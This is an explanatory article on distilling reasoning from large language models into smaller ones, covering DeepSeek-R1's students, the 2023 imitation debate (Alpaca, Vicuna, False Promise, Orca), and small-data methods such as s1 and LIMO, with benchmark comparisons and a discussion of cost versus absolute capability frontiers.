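# Distilling reasoning into small models, and whether it advances the frontier of AI capability

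## What does it mean to distil reasoning, and which frontier could it advance?

Distillation means training one machine-learning model on the output of another. The model that produces the output is the teacher, and the model that learns from it is the student, which is usually smaller and costs less to run. The idea dates from 2006. Since early 2025, developers of language models (systems that generate text one token, or word fragment, at a time) have used distillation to give small models some of large models' skill at working through problems in mathematics, programming and science.

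Some results look paradoxical because a small model outscores a much larger one. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes VibeThinker-1.5B, a model from the Chinese company Sina Weibo with 1.5 billion parameters. Its developers report that it scored 80.3 to R1's 79.8 on one year's edition of a high-school mathematics competition and 74.4 to 70.0 on the next, but only 46.7 to 71.5 on graduate-level science questions. R1 has over 400 times as many parameters as VibeThinker, but it uses only 37 billion of them for any given token, which is about 25 times VibeThinker's total.

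Such a score could mean that AI as a whole became more capable between January and November 2025, or that an ability that was expensive in January had become cheap by November. People describe both as advancing "the frontier", but the difference becomes clear once we understand what the training does.

### One problem, three kinds of training

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives one of its training examples in full. In this problem, positive real numbers a₁, …, aₙ add up to 17, and Sₙ is the smallest possible value of the sum of √((2k − 1)² + aₖ²) for k from 1 to n. Sₙ is an integer for exactly one positive integer n, and the task is to find that n.

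The example includes a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer. The trace begins by treating each square root as the hypotenuse of a right triangle, so the sum is the length of a path that moves 17 across and n² up. The shortest such path is a straight line, which nearly solves the problem. The model comes close to this observation, drops it, and reaches the same result by calculus, with Sₙ = √(n⁴ + 289). After rechecking its steps, it writes m for Sₙ and factors the equation as (m − n²)(m + n²) = 289. The only workable factors are 1 and 289, so n² = 144, n = 12 and Sₙ = 145. The mathematical examples in the same dataset average about 6,100 tokens each, and much of that length is detours and checks like these.

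A base model is a model trained on a large body of text to predict the next token. R1's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Given the problem above, a base model may continue with a solution or with another exam question, since either is a plausible continuation. But it does have some mathematical ability. When Guo and colleagues put competition questions into a template asking for reasoning and then an answer, DeepSeek-V3-Base solved 15.6% of one competition's problems before any further training had taken effect.

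Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model to reproduce example answers. The training program feeds in the problem and the whole written solution, and at every position it looks up the probability p that the model gave to the token that comes next. The loss at that position is −log p. For a token in the line that factors the equation, the loss is 1.61 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.2, and 0.22 if it gave it 0.8. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the total loss. The procedure doesn't check whether 12 is the correct answer, and the model would learn a wrong solution just as readily, so the quality of the examples matters a great deal.

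Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RL for short) uses only the answer, 12, and not the worked solution. The model writes several attempts at each question, sixteen in DeepSeek's case, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. (DeepSeek separately rewarded correct formatting.) Each attempt's value is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four of the sixteen attempts reach 12, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the correct attempts get +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training makes the token choices in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. If all sixteen fail, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

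So SFT needs someone or something to write good solutions, while RL needs only a checker and a model that already succeeds sometimes. Guo and colleagues also argue that a model trained to replicate human solutions cannot do better than the humans who wrote them, so they first trained a version of the model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by RL alone. One of the main disputes about small reasoning models is whether a similar limit applies when another model writes the solutions.

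DeepSeek's small models came from this kind of SFT. Guo and colleagues sampled several attempts at each problem from a version of R1 that had been through its first stage of RL, and kept only the correct ones. Adding about 200,000 non-reasoning examples, such as writing and translation, brought the total to roughly 800,000 samples. They used this dataset in R1's later training and to fine-tune smaller Qwen and Llama models, which other companies had built. These students therefore learned from an unfinished version of R1. They had no RL of their own, as *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also notes.

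### What "distillation" used to mean

Researchers first developed distillation for problems other than reasoning. Computer Weekly's *DeepSeek shows enterprises model distillation opportunity* traces it to *Model compression*, a 2006 paper by Cristian Bucilă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil at Cornell University. Averaging the predictions of many models is usually more accurate than using any one of them, but running them all is slow. The paper showed that a single small model could learn to imitate the whole collection.

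Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, three researchers at Google, introduced the name nine years later in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They observed that the probabilities a classifier gives to wrong answers carry information. Shown a picture of a BMW, a good image model gives a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot", information that the label "BMW" doesn't contain. A student trained to match all of the teacher's probabilities learns which things resemble each other, and so learns something about how the teacher generalises.

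A confident teacher's small probabilities are so close to zero that they barely affect training. Hinton and colleagues addressed this with a temperature, T. A neural network computes a raw score zᵢ for each option and turns the scores into probabilities by the formula exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T), normally with T = 1. Suppose three options have scores of 5, 2 and 0. At T = 1 the probabilities are 94.7%, 4.7% and 0.6%. At T = 5 they become 52.2%, 28.6% and 19.2%, which keeps the ranking but makes the smaller probabilities large enough for the student to learn from. The student trains at the higher temperature and returns to T = 1 afterwards.

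On a test of handwritten digit recognition, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities. In another variant, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training data. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after they adjusted one number, its bias against answering "3". They chose the adjustment by looking at test performance, which inflates that figure, but the student had clearly learned a good deal about 3s from the teacher's probabilities on images of other digits. In speech recognition, a distilled model reached 60.8% accuracy on short slices of audio, against 58.9% for the same model trained normally and 61.1% for the ten-model ensemble that taught it. In both experiments the student came close to the teacher but did not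 match it.

Most of what people now call distillation of reasoning is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on text that the teacher wrote, as DeepSeek did. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls this an abuse of terminology, since the original method used the teacher's full probability distribution over possible outputs. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) treats the two as versions of one technique, which is now the common usage. Matching the distribution requires access to the teacher's inner workings, or at least its scores for every token, whereas anyone who can query a model can collect its text.

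Training on probabilities also teaches the student something that a single sample of text doesn't. Suppose that, where the trace above abandons the staircase picture, the teacher gives 60% to the word that starts the calculus and 30% to one that carries on with the geometry. A student trained on the probabilities learns that both routes were plausible, while one trained on the text gets only the word the teacher happened to produce. Over many samples this evens out, because words turn up in proportion to the teacher's probabilities, so the student trained on text has the same target with more noise.

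Filtering the teacher's solutions changes what the student learns to imitate. If the teacher solves a problem in four of sixteen attempts and the developer discards the other twelve, the student trains only on correct solutions, even though the teacher usually fails on that problem. This is one reason a student might outscore its teacher, though training only on correct solutions does not guarantee that the student will produce only correct ones.

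### The tests

Four tests supply most of the scores in this field:

- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a yearly competition for high-school students in which every answer is a number. "AIME 2024" and "AIME 2025" are separate tests.
- MATH is a collection of mathematics problems in five levels of difficulty, and developers usually report results on a subset of 500, called MATH-500.
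- GPQA Diamond consists of 198 questions at PhD level in biology, physics and chemistry, and depends more on specialist knowledge than the other three do.
- LiveCodeBench draws on programming contests from a stated range of dates and scores a program by whether it passes test cases.

Scores reported under the same test name can come from different sets of problems. Xu and colleagues point out that version 6 of LiveCodeBench has two definitions, one with 131 problems and one with 454, and that the larger set generally yields higher scores.

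The usual score is pass@1, the chance that a model solves a problem in a single attempt. Evaluators estimate it by averaging over repeated attempts, 64 per problem for AIME in both the R1 and VibeThinker reports. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model with a pass@1 of 25% on a problem has a pass@16 of about 99%.

### Two frontiers

Suppose only two models exist. Model A costs 100 units to run on a set of tasks and scores 80. Model B costs 1 unit and scores 30. A developer then distils A into a new small model, C, which costs 1 unit and scores 70. Another developer later builds D, which costs 100 units and scores 85.

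| Model | Cost | Score | Best score at cost 1 | Best score at any cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100 and 1 | 80 and 30 | 30 | 80 |
| C arrives | 1 | 70 | 70 | 80 |
| D arrives | 100 | 85 | 70 | 85 |

The last column is the absolute frontier, which is the best performance any model reaches at a given date, whatever it costs. The cost-capability frontier, which economists would call a Pareto frontier, is the best performance available at each level of cost. Epoch AI uses the same idea when it suggests that Chinese developers might aim for a different trade-off between capability and low cost rather than for the top score.

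C is a very large improvement for anyone with a budget of one unit. But it leaves the absolute frontier at 80, and someone whose budget already covered A can use C only to do more of the same. D raises that frontier by 5 points but doesn't help the person with one unit, at least until someone distils D. C is roughly what researchers who measure the pace of AI call catch-up algorithmic progress, which is a fall in the compute needed to reach a level that some model has already reached.

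Cost is harder to define for real models than in the table. It can mean the price of running the model or the price of training it, and the training price depends on what is counted. Xu and colleagues put VibeThinker-1.5B's training cost at $7,800, which covers their SFT and RL but not the training of the base model.

### Three claims about small reasoning models

When a small model posts a high score, people draw conclusions of different strengths from it.

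The weakest claim is that a student has matched an older frontier model. VibeThinker-1.5B supports this claim on AIME, where it matched R1, if its developers' measurements hold up. But R1 was ten months old by then, and it was not the strongest model in Xu and colleagues' comparison. ByteDance's Seed-Thinking v1.5 scored 86.7 on AIME 2024, against 80.3 for VibeThinker. Matching an older model can move the cost-capability frontier a long way, but it cannot move the absolute frontier, because the older model had already performed at least as well.

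A stronger claim is that a student has beaten its own teacher. Testing it requires knowing which model was the teacher and measuring both models in the same way. Xu and colleagues say that most of their training data came from public datasets, and they name no teacher, so the comparison with R1 does not test this claim. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *VibeThinker-3B* that a larger successor scored 94.3 on AIME 2026. They mention "strong teacher models" but do not name them either. Even if a student did beat its teacher, the absolute frontier might not move. If C's teacher had scored 65, C would have beaten it by 5 points and still trailed A by 10.

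The most ambitious claim is that distillation helps to build a model better than any before it, which is D's position in the example. Large models are a more natural place to look for evidence of this than small ones. Hugging Face describes several large models of 2026 whose developers used RL to train separate specialists, in areas such as mathematics or coding, and then merged them by on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text and the teachers score each token. The teachers are mostly the same size as the student, so the purpose is not compression. But even if a model trained this way leads the field, distillation may not be the reason. Testing that would require comparing it with the same model trained on the same compute without the distillation step.

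## Why was training on chatbot outputs judged superficial in 2023?

Distilling chatbots became popular two years before DeepSeek released its small reasoning models, and many researchers soon judged the results superficial. In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of base models, to researchers. University labs could afford to fine-tune the smaller ones, and for a few hundred dollars they could get the good example answers they needed from OpenAI's models.

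### Copies for a few hundred dollars

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford (2023) began *Alpaca* with 175 instructions and answers written by people. They gave these as examples to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3 family, and used it to generate 52,000 similar instructions with answers for less than $500. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on this data took three hours on eight graphics processors and cost less than $100.

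Five of the authors then compared Alpaca's answers with its teacher's on everyday requests such as writing emails, without knowing which model wrote which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. The result surprised Taori and colleagues, who warned that their test was small and that Alpaca seemed to hallucinate, or state falsehoods as fact, more than its teacher. For example, it said the capital of Tanzania was Dar es Salaam, but the capital has been Dodoma since 1974.

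Vicuna followed within weeks. LMSYS, a group with members from Berkeley and several other universities, made it by fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) puts the training cost at around $300. The group had GPT-4 score pairs of answers to 80 questions, with each answer marked out of 10. Vicuna's total was 638 to ChatGPT's 693, or 92%, and LMSYS announced "90% ChatGPT quality", with a footnote calling the evaluation "fun and non-scientific".

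The full table of scores makes 92% look less impressive. LLaMA-13B without fine-tuning scored 513 to Vicuna's 694, already 74% by the same measure. Vicuna's total also depended on its opponent, ranging from 638 against ChatGPT to 704 against Alpaca on the same questions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), a later paper by the same team, described automated judges' biases towards answers in a certain position, long answers and their own writing. GPT-4 was much less affected by padded answers than the other judges were.

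### The False Promise study

In May 2023, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested the growing belief that cheap copies would soon erase the advantage of closed models. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, they fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and two sizes of LLaMA (7 billion and 13 billion) on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens. The training data came from ShareGPT conversations, exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord, and a public collection of ChatGPT answers.

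The researchers first asked 71 crowd workers to compare the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts. The workers, who again didn't know which model had written which answer, judged about 70% of the best student's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. The researchers had left out prompts about code because crowd workers can't judge code reliably.

They then ran tests with checkable answers. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, Natural Questions asks for facts found on Wikipedia, and HumanEval checks whether short programs work. Training on the broad ChatGPT data did not improve accuracy on any of them, and sometimes reduced it. For Natural Questions, they also trained on a narrow set of 6,000 question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT had written in the style of the test.

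| Training data | LLaMA 7B, % correct | LLaMA 13B, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 pairs in the style of the test | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31%, so the narrow data closed 7 points of the 13B model's 11-point gap, while the broad data widened it. Part of the fall from 20% to 15% may come from a mismatch in format, as Gudibande and colleagues suspected, because the test requires an exact match with a short reference answer and the training data consisted of conversations. The gain from the narrow data probably has a similar explanation. Six thousand other questions can't contain the answers to most of the test, so the student must largely have learned to produce facts it had already stored.

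As the researchers added imitation data, ratings from crowd workers and GPT-4 levelled off, and scores on factual tests stayed flat or fell. Using a larger base model raised both the ratings and the scores.

The extra data did make the students sound more like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered with a list, base LLaMA also used one 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the student trained on the most data and 83% for a second sample from ChatGPT. GPT-4 judged 57% of base LLaMA's answers and 98% of that student's to be authoritative in tone. In one example, ChatGPT and a student both explain how one reinforcement-learning method improves on another. Both answers have an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's list is mostly right and the student's is completely wrong. A crowd worker without the relevant training could easily rate the two answers as equal.

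Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitation can supply style and willingness to follow instructions, but not the knowledge and skill that a stronger base model gets from far more text. They argued that matching ChatGPT broadly would take either an "unwieldy" amount of imitation data or a better base model, and they recommended working on the base model. They cautioned that ChatGPT might have seen some of the tests in training, and that they had tried only simple ways of collecting data and only supervised fine-tuning.

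### How answers could teach style and false confidence

The conclusion fitted the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which *LIMA* (2023) proposed the same month. The hypothesis is that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training (the initial training on large amounts of text), and that later training mostly teaches it which format to use with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for that later training, and *LIMA* used just 1,000.

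The hypothesis is hard to test. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that its supporters rely on three seemingly unrelated kinds of evidence: that a model can be adapted with only a few examples, by changing only a few parameters, or with just a good prompt. Terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities" also lack precise definitions, so critics and supporters can use them to mean different things.

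A second argument was that imitation could do harm. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, set it out and credited it to John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. If a model is trained to reproduce the answer to a factual question and already stores the fact, it learns to use what it knows. If it doesn't store the fact, it may memorise the answer, or it may generalise and learn to produce a plausible answer whether or not it knows one. The developer usually can't tell whether the model stores the fact, and a student copying a larger teacher often won't. Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, had made the related point that a model imitating someone better informed has to guess the missing information and then acts as confidently as the person who had it.

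Readers of Goldberg's post objected that the evidence contradicted it. In OpenAI's own paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, models trained by SFT hallucinated less than the base models, and less than models trained further with reinforcement learning from human ratings. Another reader replied that the SFT model hallucinated less than the reinforcement learning model only at the largest size.

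Gekhman, Yona and colleagues ran a controlled test a year later in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They sorted factual questions by whether Google's PaLM 2-S base model could ever answer them correctly. When asked "Where is Benedict located?", the model guessed Louisiana, Texas and other wrong places but never Hubbard County, the correct answer, so they classed that fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on datasets with different shares of unknown facts and tested them on other questions.

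The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than familiar ones, and the more of them it learned, the worse it did on everything else. After 50 passes through a dataset of only unknown facts, it answered 55.8% of the test questions that the base model had reliably got right. When the researchers stopped training at the best point, after five to ten passes, it answered 95.6% of them. Removing the unknown facts from mixed datasets also prevented most of the damage. According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), later research found that newly learned answers become more probable even in contexts where they are irrelevant.

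The mechanism is real, but it probably explains little of the False Promise study's results. Gudibande and colleagues trained for a single pass over their data, while the damage in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment appeared mostly with long training. The two studies used different models and data, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### The reply from explanations

In June 2023, Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues at Microsoft replied with *Orca*. They agreed that earlier student models had learned style rather than reasoning, but blamed the training data, which mostly paired a question with a bare answer. To get explanations from the teacher models, they took questions from FLAN, a large collection of academic language tasks, and put one of 16 instructions before each, such as a request to reason step by step or to explain the answer as if to a five-year-old. ChatGPT wrote about five million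 answers and GPT-4 about one million. They trained the student, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, on ChatGPT's answers first and then on GPT-4's.

Orca scored about 50% on Big-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, matching ChatGPT and more than doubling Vicuna's score. On AGIEval, a collection of exams such as university entrance tests, it beat Vicuna by 42%. It remained well behind GPT-4 on both.

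These results don't establish that the explanations made the difference, because Orca also had roughly 70 to 85 times as many training examples as Vicuna, and its training questions came from academic tasks rather than chats. Many FLAN tasks are multiple-choice, as were the Big-Bench Hard questions used to test Orca, which would favour a student used to that format over one trained on conversations.

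Orca's match with ChatGPT also depended on how the test was run. Orca's developers gave the models no worked examples, whereas Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, gave ChatGPT three, and it scored 66.1 on Big-Bench Hard. The two teams didn't use identical question sets, but the size of the gap between ChatGPT's scores suggests that ChatGPT was performing below its best when Orca matched it.

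Wang and colleagues also provide a better-controlled comparison. They fine-tuned the same base model, LLaMA 13B, separately on each of twelve datasets. The table compares a dataset of 100,000 examples with reasoning steps written by people with two of those written by OpenAI's models. The maths score is the percentage correct on GSM, a set of grade-school word problems. The preference score is how often GPT-4 preferred the student's answers to text-davinci-003's.

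| Training data | Average answer length (tokens) | Maths | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 14.5 | – |
| Alpaca's data | 65 | 9.5 | 21.9 |
| ShareGPT conversations | 358 | 27.0 | 70.5 |
| Human-written reasoning steps | 53 | 40.0 | 6.0 |

Of the twelve students, the one trained on reasoning steps was the best at maths and among the least preferred by GPT-4. Across the datasets, GPT-4's preferences correlated at 0.96 with the number of different tokens in a student's answers. Wang and colleagues don't think GPT-4 was judging by that number alone, but a developer who relied on its preferences would have discarded the student that was best at maths.

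The reasoning steps averaged only 53 tokens, fewer than Alpaca's answers, so their content or the choice of tasks could explain their effect, but their length can't. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain partly to how well the training data covered that kind of task. The result still contradicts the strongest reading of the False Promise study, since SFT on the right examples nearly tripled a problem-solving score. Even the ShareGPT data raised the maths score, whereas Gudibande and colleagues found no gains from a similar mixture on their own tests. Wang and colleagues said that imitation could bring significant improvements if the data covered a wide range of skills.

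"How Far Can Camels Go?" also found, like Gudibande and colleagues, that the base model matters. After training on the same mixture of data, LLaMA 7B scored 25 on GSM, a test of grade-school math, while LLaMA-2 7B, which had seen twice as many tokens in pre-training, scored 37. The largest student, with 65 billion parameters, reached 59, still behind ChatGPT's 76.

### Which criticisms apply to any imitation?

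The finding that imitation does not improve problem-solving depended on the kind of answers the students saw. Gao's argument helps explain why. In the problem about the sum of square roots, a student trained on the bare answer, 12, has to reach it in a single step, and if it can't, it learns to guess. If the solution is written out, each step is smaller and follows from text already in front of it, so it is easier to learn. Vicuna-type data contained few such steps in mathematics. When Gudibande and colleagues sorted 50 ShareGPT queries by hand, they found requests for writing, general questions and code, and had no category for mathematics.

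Written steps help much less with facts. If a student model has never stored which county Benedict is in, it can't work that out by reasoning, and a reasoning trace that mentions the county in passing trains the same false confidence as a bare answer. The hallucination argument therefore still applies to students trained on long traces, and they still depend on the base model's knowledge.

Preference ratings are also unreliable for any student trained on a teacher's text, because the student learns the teacher's tone and layout even if it learns nothing else. Scores on checkable answers avoid this problem, which is one reason to take a result on AIME more seriously than Vicuna's 92%.

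Gudibande and colleagues also described imitation models as roughly "upper-bounded" by their teachers. That limit is looser when the developer discards wrong answers, as DeepSeek did. The creators of the 2023 datasets filtered for duplicates, language and general quality rather than correctness, so their students also trained on the teacher's wrong answers. DeepSeek's students also started from newer and stronger base models than LLaMA, so their success in 2025 can't be credited to the reasoning traces alone.

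## How are reasoning traces taught to a small model, and how far did R1's students get?

In January 2025 DeepSeek released six small models alongside R1, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. It trained them by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), mostly on correct solutions that a much larger model had written.

### The recipe

A developer starts with problems whose answers a program can check. The problem about the sum of square roots qualifies, because any correct solution must reach the answer 12. Programming problems need test cases, which contest websites often don't publish. When DeepSeek collected 7,655 contest problems for an earlier stage of R1's training, it had one of its models write candidate tests. DeepSeek then removed the tests that correct programs failed and kept those that exposed faulty programs.

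The teacher attempts each problem several times, and the developer discards the wrong attempts. When a simple rule couldn't compare an answer with the reference, DeepSeek used another of its models, DeepSeek-V3, to judge whether they matched. The developer also discards correct attempts that switch from English to Chinese halfway through, as those from early versions of R1 sometimes did. DeepSeek also removed traces with long paragraphs or blocks of code.

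*DeepSeek-R1* reports that the finished dataset has 804,745 examples with an average length of 5,355 tokens. Mathematics and code make up 75% of the examples and 92% of the tokens, while other science problems make up about 1%. The total of 4.3 billion tokens is nearly thirty times the largest dataset in the False Promise study. DeepSeek estimated that the computing time to create its fine-tuning data cost $10,000, excluding the cost of training the model that wrote the traces.

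The last step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Each student went through the dataset two or three times. DeepSeek did no RL on the released students, although it had found that RL improved distilled models further. Epoch AI writes that DeepSeek trained the students on R1's token probabilities, but DeepSeek describes ordinary fine-tuning on text.

### How close the students came to R1

The 1.5B and 7B Qwen students started from models that Alibaba, Qwen's developer, had already specialised in mathematics, while the 14B and 32B students started from general base models. DeepSeek published no scores for any of these models before fine-tuning. The nearest figures come from *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the chat version of the 32B student's base model. The table also includes o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in September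 2024.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| 32B student | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| 14B student | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| 7B student | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| 1.5B student | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| o1-mini | 63.6 | 90.0 | 60.0 | 53.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 | – |

The 32B student beat o1-mini on all four tests, but the size of its lead on AIME 2024 depends on which o1-mini score is right. DeepSeek reports 63.6 for o1-mini, which gives the student a lead of 9 points, while Muennighoff and colleagues list 70.0, which cuts the lead to 2.6. The test has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, more than the smaller lead.

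The 32B student beat an earlier frontier model, o1-preview, in competition mathematics but not in graduate-level science. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first public reasoning model, four months before R1. The student beat its AIME score of 44.6 by 28 points and its MATH-500 score of 85.5 by 9 points, but fell 11 points short of its GPQA score of 73.3.

R1 scored higher than all six students on all four tests, so the students, like model C in the earlier example, did not advance the absolute frontier.

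The gap between a student and R1 depended on the test. The 7B student trailed R1 by 4.5 points on MATH-500 and by 24 points on AIME, whose problems are harder. Even the 1.5B student beat GPT-4o, OpenAI's main non-reasoning model at the time, by 28.9 to 9.3 on AIME, but it trailed GPT-4o by 33.8 to 49.9 on GPQA. Guessing on GPQA would score about 25, since each question has four answer choices.

A student's starting model mattered as well as its size. DeepSeek's largest student, built on Llama 70B, scored 70.0 on AIME, slightly below the 32B Qwen student, but 65.2 on GPQA, slightly above it.

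DeepSeek also reported majority-vote scores, where a model attempts each AIME problem 64 times and submits its most common answer. R1 and the 70B Llama student both scored 86.7, and the 7B and 32B Qwen students both scored 83.3, a difference of one problem. Even the 7B student therefore nearly matched R1 by majority vote, although its individual attempts were correct much less often than R1's.

### Could the small model have learned this by itself?

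To test whether its students needed a teacher, DeepSeek trained the 32B student's base model by RL alone on mathematics, code and science. Training ran for more than 10,000 steps, each with 32 problems and 16 attempts per problem, for a total of over five million attempts.

| 32B model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL alone | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
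| SFT on the teacher's traces | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

RL did help, bringing the model roughly level with QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's own reasoning model of the same size, but it still fell far short of the distilled student. A 671-billion-parameter model solves more problems than a 32-billion-parameter one, so the traces gave the student worked solutions to problems on which its own attempts might all have failed, which would have left RL nothing to reinforce.

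DeepSeek had more trouble with smaller models. Its early attempts at RL on 7B and 16B models didn't produce meaningful gains on AIME, because the models repeated themselves as their answers grew longer. But it also reports that RL took Qwen2-Math-7B, Alibaba's specialised mathematics model, to 22.3 on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 for the ordinary chat version. Specialised pre-training may explain the difference, but DeepSeek didn't test this.

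These experiments don't compare the two methods at equal cost. Distillation looks cheap partly because someone else has already paid for the teacher, and DeepSeek reported spending $294,000 on R1's own fine-tuning and RL, on top of the cost of the base model. DeepSeek also tried only its own version of RL, so a better one might have narrowed the gap. The company, which did most to popularise distillation, concluded that the method is economical and effective, but that going beyond existing levels of intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale RL.

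### How few examples are enough?

DeepSeek never said that a student needs 800,000 examples, and within weeks two university-led teams had reported large gains from about a thousand.

To train s1, Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources, including past AIME problems and a Stanford qualifying exam in probability. Google's Gemini Flash Thinking, a reasoning model, wrote a trace for each. The researchers removed badly formatted questions and any that either of two Qwen models could solve, leaving 24,496. They then repeatedly picked a subject area at random and drew a question from it, favouring those with long traces, until they had 1,000 questions across 50 areas. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors.

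The student's AIME score rose from 26.7 to 50.0. The researchers then used a technique they call budget forcing while the model was running. Whenever the student tried to stop reasoning, the program blocked the marker that ends the trace and inserted the word "Wait". In their example, the student first counts two r's in "raspberry", then continues after "Wait", rereads the word and finds three. Budget forcing raised the AIME score to 56.7, or two more problems out of 30. The gains levelled off after about six insertions, and too many could trap the model in loops.

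Four 32B students trained on traces from three teachers allow a rough comparison of dataset sizes. Sky-T1 and Bespoke-32B are open models from other groups. Most of the scores come from the developers' own reports.

| Student | Examples | Teacher | Student's AIME | Teacher's AIME | Student's GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1, without budget forcing | 1,000 | Gemini Flash Thinking | 50.0 | 60.0 | 56.6 |
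| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 43.3 | 50.0 | 56.8 |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | R1 | 63.3 | 79.8 | 58.1 |
| DeepSeek's 32B student | 800,000 | R1 | 72.6 | 79.8 | 62.1 |

The first thousand examples produced about half of the total gain on AIME, and the next several hundred thousand produced the rest. The teacher seems to have mattered too, since Sky-T1 and Bespoke-32B were trained on equally large datasets but scored 20 points apart. None of the four students beat its teacher on AIME. Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether 1,000 examples could ever match DeepSeek's 800,000.

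The choice of questions made a large difference in their tests. Scores on AIME were around 30% worse on average when they picked 1,000 examples at random, or by trace length or subject variety alone. Training on all 59,000 examples gave no substantial improvement over the selected 1,000.

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on only 817 examples. They started from tens of millions of problems, removed those that a 7B mathematics model could solve within a few attempts, and kept only problems on which even R1 and its 32B student often failed. They used official solutions where these existed. The model scored 57.1 on AIME and 94.8 on MATH.

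Ye and colleagues contrast this with an earlier model that scored 6.5 on AIME after SFT on about a hundred times as much data. That is a weak baseline, since Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 26.7 in Muennighoff and colleagues' test without training on reasoning traces. The comparison may be better evidence that the earlier data was poor than that a few examples are enough.

Their explanation extends the idea in *LIMA* that fine-tuning mostly draws out what a model learned in pre-training. They argue that a model that has already learned enough mathematics needs only a few good demonstrations of how to use it, provided it has room to reason at length. As evidence that recent models have learned more, they write that Llama 2 was pre-trained on 1.8 trillion tokens of all kinds, while Llama 3 was pre-trained on 3.7 trillion tokens of mathematical text alone.

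If they are right, a small dataset brings out an ability that the base model already had. Distillation would then be an efficient way to reach the student's limits but a poor way to exceed them. However, recent base models may also have been pre-trained on reasoning traces, since such text began to spread online after OpenAI's o1 appeared. Because of this possibility, DeepSeek ran its RL experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which predates o1. Part of the ability that a thousand examples bring out could therefore come from earlier, unrecorded distillation.

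### Do the traces have to be right?

DeepSeek discarded wrong solutions, but Muennighoff and colleagues kept them because they wanted the student to learn the process of reasoning. Their automatic grader marked only 53.6% of the 1,000 traces correct, yet the student gained 23 points on AIME. A later version, s1.1, replaced Gemini's traces with R1's, as *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* describes, and the share of correct traces rose to 63.0%. The new model was better, but the change of teacher could explain that as easily as the higher share of correct traces.

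The result is less strange given that SFT trains on every token in a trace, and the final answer makes up only a few of the several thousand. A trace that goes wrong near the end of a hard problem can still contain many sound steps, including attempts to check earlier work. A mistake would take up much more of a bare answer of the kind that Vicuna's users collected.

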